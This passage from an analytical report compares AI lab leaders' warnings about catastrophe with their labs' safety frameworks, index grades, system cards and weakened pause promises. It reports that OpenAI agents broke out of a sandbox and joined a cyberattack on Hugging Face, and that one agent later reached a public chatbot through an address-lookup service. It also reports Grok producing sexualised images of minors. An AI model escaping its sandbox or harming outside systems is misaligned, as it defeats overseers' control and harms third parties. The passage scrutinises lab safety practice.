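That October, at an investment summit in Riyadh, Musk said AI was "most likely going to be great" but put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. He was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). His estimate has changed little since. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts it at around 20%, close to Dario Amodei's. On 1 December 2026, he told Tablet magazine that the chance of AI escaping control and destroying humanity was not zero, according to 新浪网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

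Musk's view of what should be done about the risk has changed more. In 2023 he wanted a pause. In July 2026 he said AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, but he had decided to "look on the bright side". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* calls this a choice that conveniently serves his interests. He also expects humans to lose control within ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the magazine's summary of the interview.

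In October Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that the threat remained but that no individual could stop a global race. He said he could either watch or take part, and that taking part might let him correct the technology's course (Chinese translation in 虎嗅网, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能*, 2026). *Маск* (Колиниченко, 2026) reports that he still supports slowing development. His case for taking part is the familiar argument that AI's danger is a reason to build it, which doesn't excuse a founder for weak testing.

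### Frameworks that arrive with deadlines

xAI has published four versions of its safety framework, each close to an outside deadline.

| Version | Main commitments | Nearby deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, 10 February 2025 | Covers only future models not yet in development; promises an update within three months | Paris summit, where frameworks promised at Seoul were due |
| 20 August 2025 | Covers malicious use and loss of control, with a numerical limit on dishonesty | EU duties on new models began on 2 August |
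| 30 December 2025 | Adds compliance with California law; sets numerical limits on dishonesty and on answers to dangerous biology and chemistry questions | California's SB 53 took effect in January |
| 30 June 2026 | Covers four kinds of risk; allows release only if xAI finds the risks "acceptable"; sets no numerical limits | EU enforcement powers began on 2 August |

The February draft (xAI, 2025) excluded every model xAI was then training or selling. xAI missed its own three-month deadline for finalizing it, as Dataconomy (2025) reported that May, and the non-profit SaferAI rated the company's risk management "very weak". xAI published the final version (xAI, 2025) in August, three months late.

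For loss of control, xAI promised to release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that asks a model a question neutrally, then pressures it to lie and compares the answers. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and MASK doesn't test whether a model would resist shutdown or sabotage its developers' work. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues harmful aims of its own, and added that xAI had not replied.

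xAI did better on biological and chemical weapons. With outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, it identified the steps where an attacker would most need help, such as getting round controls on restricted supplies or growing a pathogen in animal cells. Filters watch for those narrow topics and block the answer. The December framework also required that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on a test that xAI had built with SecureBio. That is a real threshold, and more specific than much of what its competitors publish.

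The June 2026 version replaced both numbers with a promise to release a model only if xAI judges the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin (xAI, 2026), but it doesn't define "acceptable" or name who decides. It also dropped an explicit promise to protect employees who anonymously report breaches of the framework. Other parts are stricter. xAI now assesses manipulation as a separate risk, promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and treats cyberattacks as a core danger. In December, it relied on basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks because its models were less skilled than human professionals.

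In both versions, xAI calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". The framework is closer in tone to Arthur Mensch than to Musk, who predicted three weeks after the June version took effect that humans would lose control within a decade.

Legal requirements explain the timing and form of these documents better than Musk's beliefs do. He had been warning about AI for more than a decade before xAI wrote its first draft, and the last two versions use definitions from the California statute and the EU's code. But legal requirements don't explain why xAI's documents are weaker than those of American rivals subject to the same laws.

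### System cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without disclosing any safety testing, and Fortune reports that it had done the same with earlier versions. Its first system card appeared in August, with the finished framework. Since then disclosure has become more regular. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes testing before release for abuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous abilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports assessments of weapons, cyberattack and manipulation abilities.

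SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. The lab now operates as SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Grok 4.5 as the first model the lab released after the listing. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reports that the model came out on 9 July without a model card, but the claim needs some caution because Park's outlet seems to use AI reporters. SpaceXAI did publish the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, so at worst the card was late.

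SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists far more safety tests than anything Mistral or Cohere is known to have published. The tests include hacking challenges, practical virology questions, jailbreaks, child safety and self-harm. The company also corrected several results five days later and listed the changes. But it says the card's main purpose is to detail what the model can do, and safety takes up about eleven of forty pages. The contents list has little on loss of control, Musk's main fear, beyond a revised version of MASK and a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

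The card also includes results on how well Grok 4.6 speeds up AI research, which the index's reviewers had found no xAI data on. SpaceXAI presents this ability as one of the model's selling points, while other labs test for it as a possible danger because an AI that improves AI could make progress too fast to control.

xAI also advertises that it will "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". This seems aimed at Anthropic, whose Fable 5 passes some risky requests to a weaker model. Advertising that Grok lacks a competitor's safeguard makes commercial sense, but it is odd for a lab whose founder puts the chance of disaster at around one in five.

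Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the next model, in September, came with safety improvements.

### Sexualised images and military work

Dataconomy's May 2025 report mentioned that Grok would undress women in photographs when users asked. By early 2026 this had become a scandal. The index's reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material on a mass scale and that people had used it to "nudify" others, including minors. On 22 January the non-profit Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after testing its app, website and X account. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) lists poor age checks and failing moderation among the problems.

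These harms are severe but don't involve mass casualties, so they don't directly test whether Musk's fear of extinction affects his lab, though they do test whether xAI acts on a known problem. In its framework of 30 December, xAI argued that putting Grok on X made it safer, because the public could scrutinise its answers and the company could monitor them and respond rapidly. Yet the press had reported the undressing problem more than seven months earlier, and xAI had not fixed it.

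xAI has otherwise said little to its critics. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, mentions a debate early in 2026 about the lack of safety work at xAI, and says that Musk also went hard after Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic. The company didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, the first time it had failed to do so since the index began.

xAI seeks military work "without ideological constraints", according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and later dropped the bans, while the institute describes xAI as already pursuing such contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to one of them in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling xAI's safety record concerning. The headline of Field, in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, refers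 to an episode in July 2025 when Grok attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

### How the index graded xAI

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The reviewers gave it an F for current harms, existential safety, and governance, and nothing better than a D elsewhere. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. One described "gaping holes" in its testing. They credited the framework with some useful analysis of threats but considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure linked a breach to a decision about release and no audit or oversight body existed. They also noted a gap between what Musk says and what the company does, including its silence on most questions of AI policy.

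Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both count towards current harms, but that domain is only a sixth of the total. To cause the whole drop, xAI's grade in it would have had to fall from about a B to an F, and even Anthropic, the best performer, got only a B-. Poorer disclosure could also explain part of the drop, since xAI didn't return the survey. The index's evidence predates xAI's latest framework and longer system cards. The system cards might raise xAI's marks for testing, while the loss of the numerical limits might lower its mark for the framework.

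### Why Musk's fear hasn't produced more testing

Unlike Sutskever, who couldn't get the computing power OpenAI had promised his team, Musk can't blame a lack of control. He holds more than 80% of SpaceX's voting shares, and he defends that control as a way to pursue a colony on Mars even if it depresses short-term profits. He could also use those votes to hold back a model.

Competition is a better explanation. Fortune (2025) argues that Musk put speed ahead of safety because he was eager to catch and then overtake his "nemesis". At the launch of Grok 4, xAI's Jimmy Ba boasted that even Grok 2 had been only a concept twelve months earlier. A company moving at that pace might well leave the system card until later. But Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same race and test far more, so haste alone can't explain why xAI does less. The problem has also persisted as xAI has caught up. In August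 2026, six weeks after xAI removed its numerical thresholds, Grok 4.6 ranked second to Anthropic's Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis's test of professional work.

Musk's own theory of safety may matter more. He thinks an AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe will be safe by nature. He told Isaacson that forcing a model to accept two contradictory claims drives it towards a kind of madness, citing HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to deliver the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and resolves the conflict by killing them. Musk thinks a curious AI would find human civilisation worth preserving. He expects it to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and doesn't think humans can keep final control over something so much more intelligent.

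Someone who believes this could sincerely fear extinction and still see little point in testing whether a model would resist shutdown. On this reading, Musk's beliefs about what makes AI safe shape xAI's practice, rather than his beliefs about how dangerous it is.

The theory has two weaknesses. Curiosity is a poor guarantee of kindness, since curious people also experiment on chimpanzees, and a truthful model could help a terrorist by giving accurate instructions. xAI's practice doesn't fit the theory well either. If honesty is the main safeguard, xAI should demand a great deal of it, but its threshold allowed a model to lie almost half the time. Musk calls Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking", but the phrase is a poor description of what xAI measures. In the benchmark results that the institute collected, Mistral's model also beat Grok on truthfulness.

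Some of Musk's warnings also helped him in his dispute with OpenAI. In 2026, while suing the company over its departure from its founding purpose, he told jurors that AI "could kill us all." A jury is more likely to care about a broken safety mission if it thinks the stakes are enormous, so that remark is weaker evidence of what he believes. But he was already giving warnings in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and he continued to give them after he lost in court.

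In July 2026 Musk suggested that leading labs, including Chinese ones, spend a week or two inspecting each other's models before release and report any dangers to the US and Chinese governments. He said he would talk to Sam Altman if necessary. The idea is sensible because rivals would have the skill and the motive to find faults. But Musk could let outside inspectors examine Grok without waiting for an agreement.

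### Zhang Peng's signature

Zhang signed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, apparently the only head of the nine companies in the index to do so. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Both the statement and the pause letter that Musk signed were projects of the Future of Life Institute. Zhang falls under "warns" by the rubric used for other leaders, although one signature reveals much less about his reasoning than Musk's many interviews reveal about Musk's.

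By June 2026 Z.ai was sixteen months late with the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. It has supported work on such frameworks, including Tse and colleagues' guidance for open-weight models, but that work offers recommendations for developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to anything for its own models.

The signature required little commercial sacrifice from Z.ai. It places no restriction on the company until governments impose a ban, which would apply to every developer and would stop the leading American labs before it affected a company some way behind them. A framework would be less dramatic but would commit Z.ai to tests and limits whatever its competitors did. Zhang may well be sincere, but the evidence for that would be stronger if he had also accepted a restriction that applied to Z.ai alone.

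### DeepSeek under the same rules

DeepSeek is a useful comparison because it works under the same national rules, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says almost nothing in public. It scored 0.47 against Z.ai's 0.88. Both companies got an F for risk assessment, existential safety and governance, so Z.ai is not ahead in testing for catastrophic abilities or planning for superintelligence. It should be ahead in those areas if Zhang's concern accounts for the difference in scores.

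| | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | D- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | F | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D- |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D |
| Returned the 2026 survey | Yes | No | No |

Z.ai's biggest advantage over DeepSeek is in its current harms score, which depends partly on benchmarks of how well models refuse harmful requests. Chinese law gives companies a strong reason to care about refusals. Providers must file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments before they launch a service, label AI-generated content and meet rules on what models refuse. Penalties reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. A recommended national standard explains how to do the security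 assessment. It isn't binding on its own, but regulators consult it when they judge compliance.

No binding Chinese rule explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The pattern therefore matches the companies' legal duties fairly well. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do best on things the state checks, and none of the three Chinese companies does well on the risks that the state's rules leave out. But neither legal duties nor the release of weights can explain why DeepSeek does worse than the other two on refusals, since Z.ai also releases its weights.

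The institute suggests that Chinese firms may make few voluntary commitments because they expect the government to set the rules. This is a reasonable defence of DeepSeek, which wasn't among the original Seoul signatories. The defence is weaker for Z.ai, which chose to make a public promise and didn't keep it.

### What the signature added

Z.ai answered the institute's survey, which asks about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety teams. The reviewers called Z.ai more transparent than other Chinese companies and credited it with a dedicated safety team, some ability to respond to incidents, and some protection against threats from models it uses internally. Companies rarely publish details about internal use, so the reviewers probably based that last credit partly on the survey. Z.ai's willingness to answer sets it slightly apart from DeepSeek and xAI.

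But the reviewers found almost nothing on the subject of the statement Zhang signed. They concluded that Z.ai defers entirely to government guidance on existential safety, which they called "complete passivity" for a company building highly advanced AI. They also found no published governance structure or whistleblower policy. Deferring to the government is at least consistent with asking for a ban, because both leave the decision to the government. However, the government hasn't yet set rules for frontier risks, so Z.ai has very little guidance to follow.

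Comparing Z.ai with Alibaba Cloud makes it hard to credit Zhang's signature with any effect on practice. Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey and its head apparently didn't sign the statement, but it scored 0.87 to Z.ai's 0.88. The index counts both the survey and the signature in Z.ai's favour under information sharing, yet both companies got a D in that category.

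## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: warnings, testing and weakened promises

The leaders of xAI and Z.ai warn about catastrophe but run labs with poor safety grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit much better with the idea that leaders' beliefs predict safety practices. Their leaders also warn about catastrophe, and the labs had the three highest scores in the July 2026 AI Safety Index: 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. But all three labs have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

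### What the three leaders have said

Dario Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes at roughly 25%. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks. By September both he and Sam Altman were calling for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

Altman's public views have been less consistent. He sounded afraid of machine intelligence in 2015 and fairly relaxed about it in 2025. In November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that cost humanity control of its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under the rubric used for other leaders, he counts as "warns" in 2015 and 2026 and "silent or mixed" in 2025.

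Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and has said he would support a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these offers are heavily conditional. Several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms, and no company has offered to go first. The proposals also don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

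### Testing and disclosure

| Domain of the index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

The index gives some credit for what leaders say, which helps all three labs. Risk assessment is the fairest domain for comparing belief with practice, because the reviewers graded tests the companies had carried out rather than promises. The three labs got the same grade in that domain, well above every other company's.

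All three companies test versions of their models that don't refuse harmful requests, and give them tools and supporting software that bring out more of their abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes biology tests that cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including practical matters such as fixing problems in the laboratory. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether models scheme and whether they can do AI research without human help. Google DeepMind gives slightly less detail in its model cards.

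The strongest evidence for the belief explanation from Anthropic's record is the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced in May 2025, which include filters that block dangerous material on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic applied them even though, according to Anthropic (2026), it was often unsure whether its models had crossed the thresholds that called for such measures. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

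Neither the EU's nor California's duties had begun in May 2025, and most customers had little reason to pay for such safeguards. Amodei has also written about the danger of biological weapons. ASL-3 is therefore close to what one would expect to see if a founder's belief caused a precaution. However, Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable, so ASL-3 doesn't show what the company would do if a precaution were very expensive.

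Practices also spread between labs. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges borrowing ideas from Anthropic and Meta. A worried founder can therefore improve testing at a rival lab whose leader is less worried, and comparing the two labs would miss that part of the founder's influence.

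The three labs' lead is much smaller on current harms, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind barely beat Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Reviewers cited lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to self-harm and suicide, including one that accused OpenAI of removing safeguards over time. This pattern mostly fits the idea that founders' beliefs explain their labs' safety practices, since fear of catastrophe should lead to more testing for weapons and loss-of-control risks but wouldn't necessarily make chatbots safer for vulnerable teenagers.

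Even the testing for catastrophic risks can come too late. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use", and a model that might escape or sabotage research could do so during that period. No other company disclosed the timing of its tests, so the others may be no better.

### The promises to pause

Anthropic's first policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. By May 2025 the promise was more specific. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would monitor each model during training. If the model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, which protects a model from theft, Anthropic would "pause training until"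 it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

In a footnote to the old policy, Anthropic had already said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations, it says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

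- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it worries about. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026), but any company is free to do that.

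Anthropic said it made the change because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND judged that protecting models from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace of development. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider "heightened competition" was a factor.

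People disagree about whether this broke a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity says the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that it was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. A commenter on LessWrong replied that employees had told them more than a dozen times that it was binding. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also say the old policy contained a commitment to pause. The footnote partly defends Anthropic, but it covered only a specific danger from a competitor. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it conceded that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen".

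OpenAI retreated less. Its 2025 framework still requires it to "halt further development" of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. But OpenAI added that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce its own change and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to stay more protective than the competitor.

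These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and its leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group. OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a competitor's reckless release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could help.

Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. The newer version also covers manipulation, models that pursue their own aims, and risks from models used inside the company. Reviewers couldn't tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. They also saw that developers commonly allow themselves to apply their rules less strictly if competitors don't have similar ones. Meta has loosened its pledge as well.

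Axios notes that several of the index's reviewers have long worried about advanced AI, so they may judge any retreat harshly. But the change is clear from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own wording.

### Worried leaders in a race

Anthropic's promise did not survive, which suggests that a leader's fear of catastrophe isn't enough to make a lab restrain itself. Amodei was still in charge and had published his essay only a month earlier. Under the policy, the chief executive also helps to propose any changes, so it is hard to argue that others overruled him. Anthropic said that the competition and politics around it had changed, as had its view of how hard the next safeguards would be.

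OpenAI's change is weaker evidence against the idea that founders' beliefs predict their labs' safety practices. It came in April 2025, and Altman sounded fairly relaxed about superintelligence that year, so a shift in his beliefs could explain the change.

Amodei's defenders can reply that a worried founder should have dropped the promise, on the familiar argument that it is better for careful developers to stay at the front. This position is coherent, and the old promise had a real flaw, because if nobody knows how to meet a safety standard, a promise to stop until someone meets it could mean stopping indefinitely. But the defenders' argument also implies that outsiders can't tell from a founder's fear whether the lab will stop, since that fear could lead to a pause or be the reason for refusing one.

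When Anthropic weakened the promise, it added new disclosure and review duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It needs an outside review if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research. A founder's fear of catastrophe seems able to secure research, testing and disclosure, which cost money but let a lab keep competing, and some of which also help it sell its models. That fear has not secured a binding promise to stop even if other labs continue, which could make the lab fall behind.

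### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI voluntarily paused training twice in 2026. In July, thousands of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a sandbox, a test environment closed off from the internet. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

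On 20 September, an agent escaped again. It was not allowed to use the internet, but it found it could reach a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. Altman and Brockman later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

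No known law or agreement with competitors required these pauses, so labs do sometimes stop on their own. But the pauses are hard to attribute to Altman's fear of superintelligence. Any company whose software was attacking other people's systems would have ordinary reasons to switch it off, including lawsuits and angry lawmakers. A chief executive who thought extinction was science fiction would probably have done the same.

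OpenAI's framework doesn't seem to have triggered the first pause either. The pause began in late July, but OpenAI concluded only on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements, so the framework probably had some effect. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was at the Critical level and described the safeguards for its release.

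A more convincing case of restraint would be a lab that stopped because of a test result, before anything went wrong outside the company.

### Limited release and outside evaluators

Anthropic came closer to this in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The restriction cost Anthropic sales and addressed a danger it had found in testing. It also made the model famous, which is why Arthur Mensch called it marketing. The restriction applied to release rather than training, and it was fairly short. In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds.

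Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This partly addresses a complaint by one of the index's reviewers that Anthropic had no independent audit. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently but work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

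METR's findings in November 2026 showed why outside access matters. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. So even the lab with the best grade for information sharing had given the public too reassuring a picture. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible safety reason, but a company protecting trade secrets would also redact such evidence.

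Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic said in a securities filing that November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold doesn't in itself oblige Anthropic to pause. The July 2026 version of the policy still has the appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

In their November proposal, Altman and Brockman also suggest that labs agree on shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each lab would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. They would measure progress by how well a model predicts text. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. OpenAI could set and publish its own first limit, which would show how much it is prepared to give up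 if no other lab follows.

### Safety talk and lobbying

All three labs complain that careful developers risk falling behind careless ones, a problem that laws binding every developer could solve. A leader who has dropped a promise for fear of careless competitors should therefore support regulation. But the index's reviewers found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's public messaging differed from their positions on legislation. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, so the panel isn't neutral on this subject.

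In August 2025, for example, while California's legislature was considering the transparency bill SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had signed the EU code, so its proposal would have largely excused it from the state's own requirements, though there is a reasonable case for sparing companies duplicate paperwork. Since the law passed, OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

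At Google the gap is between Hassabis and the parent company. The institute recommends that Google DeepMind align its policy positions with its leaders' stated safety commitments. Hassabis runs the lab, but Google has its own lobbyists and a chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who has talked about the risk of missing out. The gap may therefore be weak evidence about whether Hassabis is sincere. Ilya Sutskever had a similar problem when he led OpenAI's Superalignment team.

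The institute doesn't include Anthropic in this criticism. Anthropic says it has championed transparency laws and that its own policy helped inform the rules in California, New York and the EU. Supporting such laws is consistent with Amodei's warnings, but they add little burden for Anthropic because they mostly require documents it was already publishing.

A dispute with the Pentagon cost Anthropic more: it lost a contract after refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The company has therefore kept to some limits when doing so was expensive, but those limits were narrow. When interviewers later pressed Amodei about an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because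 a human had made the final decision.

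## Meta: practice after a change of leaders and release policy

Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their promises while the same people were in charge, whereas Meta's leadership changed along with its practices. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Meta put a new person in charge of AI, lost its best-known sceptic about AI risk, and kept the weights of its main new model private. It also began to test and disclose more.

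### LeCun, Zuckerberg and the Llama models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He thought language models were far from real intelligence because they can't plan well or understand the physical world. He also argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, and that engineers would choose the goals of the systems they built. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the debate to a moral panic.

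Mark Zuckerberg was less dismissive. In a 2024 interview, he accepted concern about bioweapons but called AI deception a theoretical risk. He said he worried more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", such as a hostile government or company. These views fit the code "silent or mixed".

That fear can support publishing model weights, since no single bad actor would have a big advantage if everyone had powerful AI. Zuckerberg made this case in an open letter in July 2024, adding that outsiders can inspect open models and find their flaws. He also gave business reasons. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, and it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's models.

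The safety information Meta published with its open Llama models was uneven. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported testing whether the model helped volunteers plan chemical or biological attacks or hack into computers, and found no significant benefit over using the internet alone. Meta ran these tests for catastrophic misuse while its chief scientist was calling existential risk nonsense. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a much briefer account of such tests. That December, the Future of Life Institute asked Meta for more substantial model cards, clearer testing methods and more caution about releasing weights.

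Meta published its first safety framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline set at Seoul. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, Meta promised not to release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and to stop developing any critical-risk model. The Effective Altruism Forum critique *Meta Frontier AI Framework* called the commitment very high-level and the proposed safeguards unpromising. Meta made these promises before its new AI leaders arrived.

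### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | First safety framework |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 released with open weights |
| June 2025 | Alexandr Wang hired to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| July 2025 | Meta declines to sign the EU's Code of Practice; Zuckerberg signals more caution about open weights |
| November 2025 | LeCun leaves |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
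| April 2026 | Second framework; Muse Spark released without its weights |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 offered to outside developers through an API |

Wang came from Scale AI, a company he co-founded that prepares data for training AI models. In a March 2025 paper with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, he called superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security" and warned that it could help "rogue actors to engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure". These remarks fit the code "warns" and predate his job at Meta, but Scale AI had defence contracts, and a warning about national security suited its business.

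Since then he has given a more commercial reason for being careful. The Future of Life Institute records him saying of AI assistants that know their users intimately that "people aren't going to hire us for the job" if Meta isn't responsible. He has also urged people to take superintelligence seriously and rethink their other assumptions in light of it.

Zuckerberg's message changed soon after Wang arrived. In a July 2025 public letter, he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, but said it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nine months later Meta released Muse Spark, which *Life After Llama* describes as a closed model and a turn away from the Llama strategy.

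### The second framework

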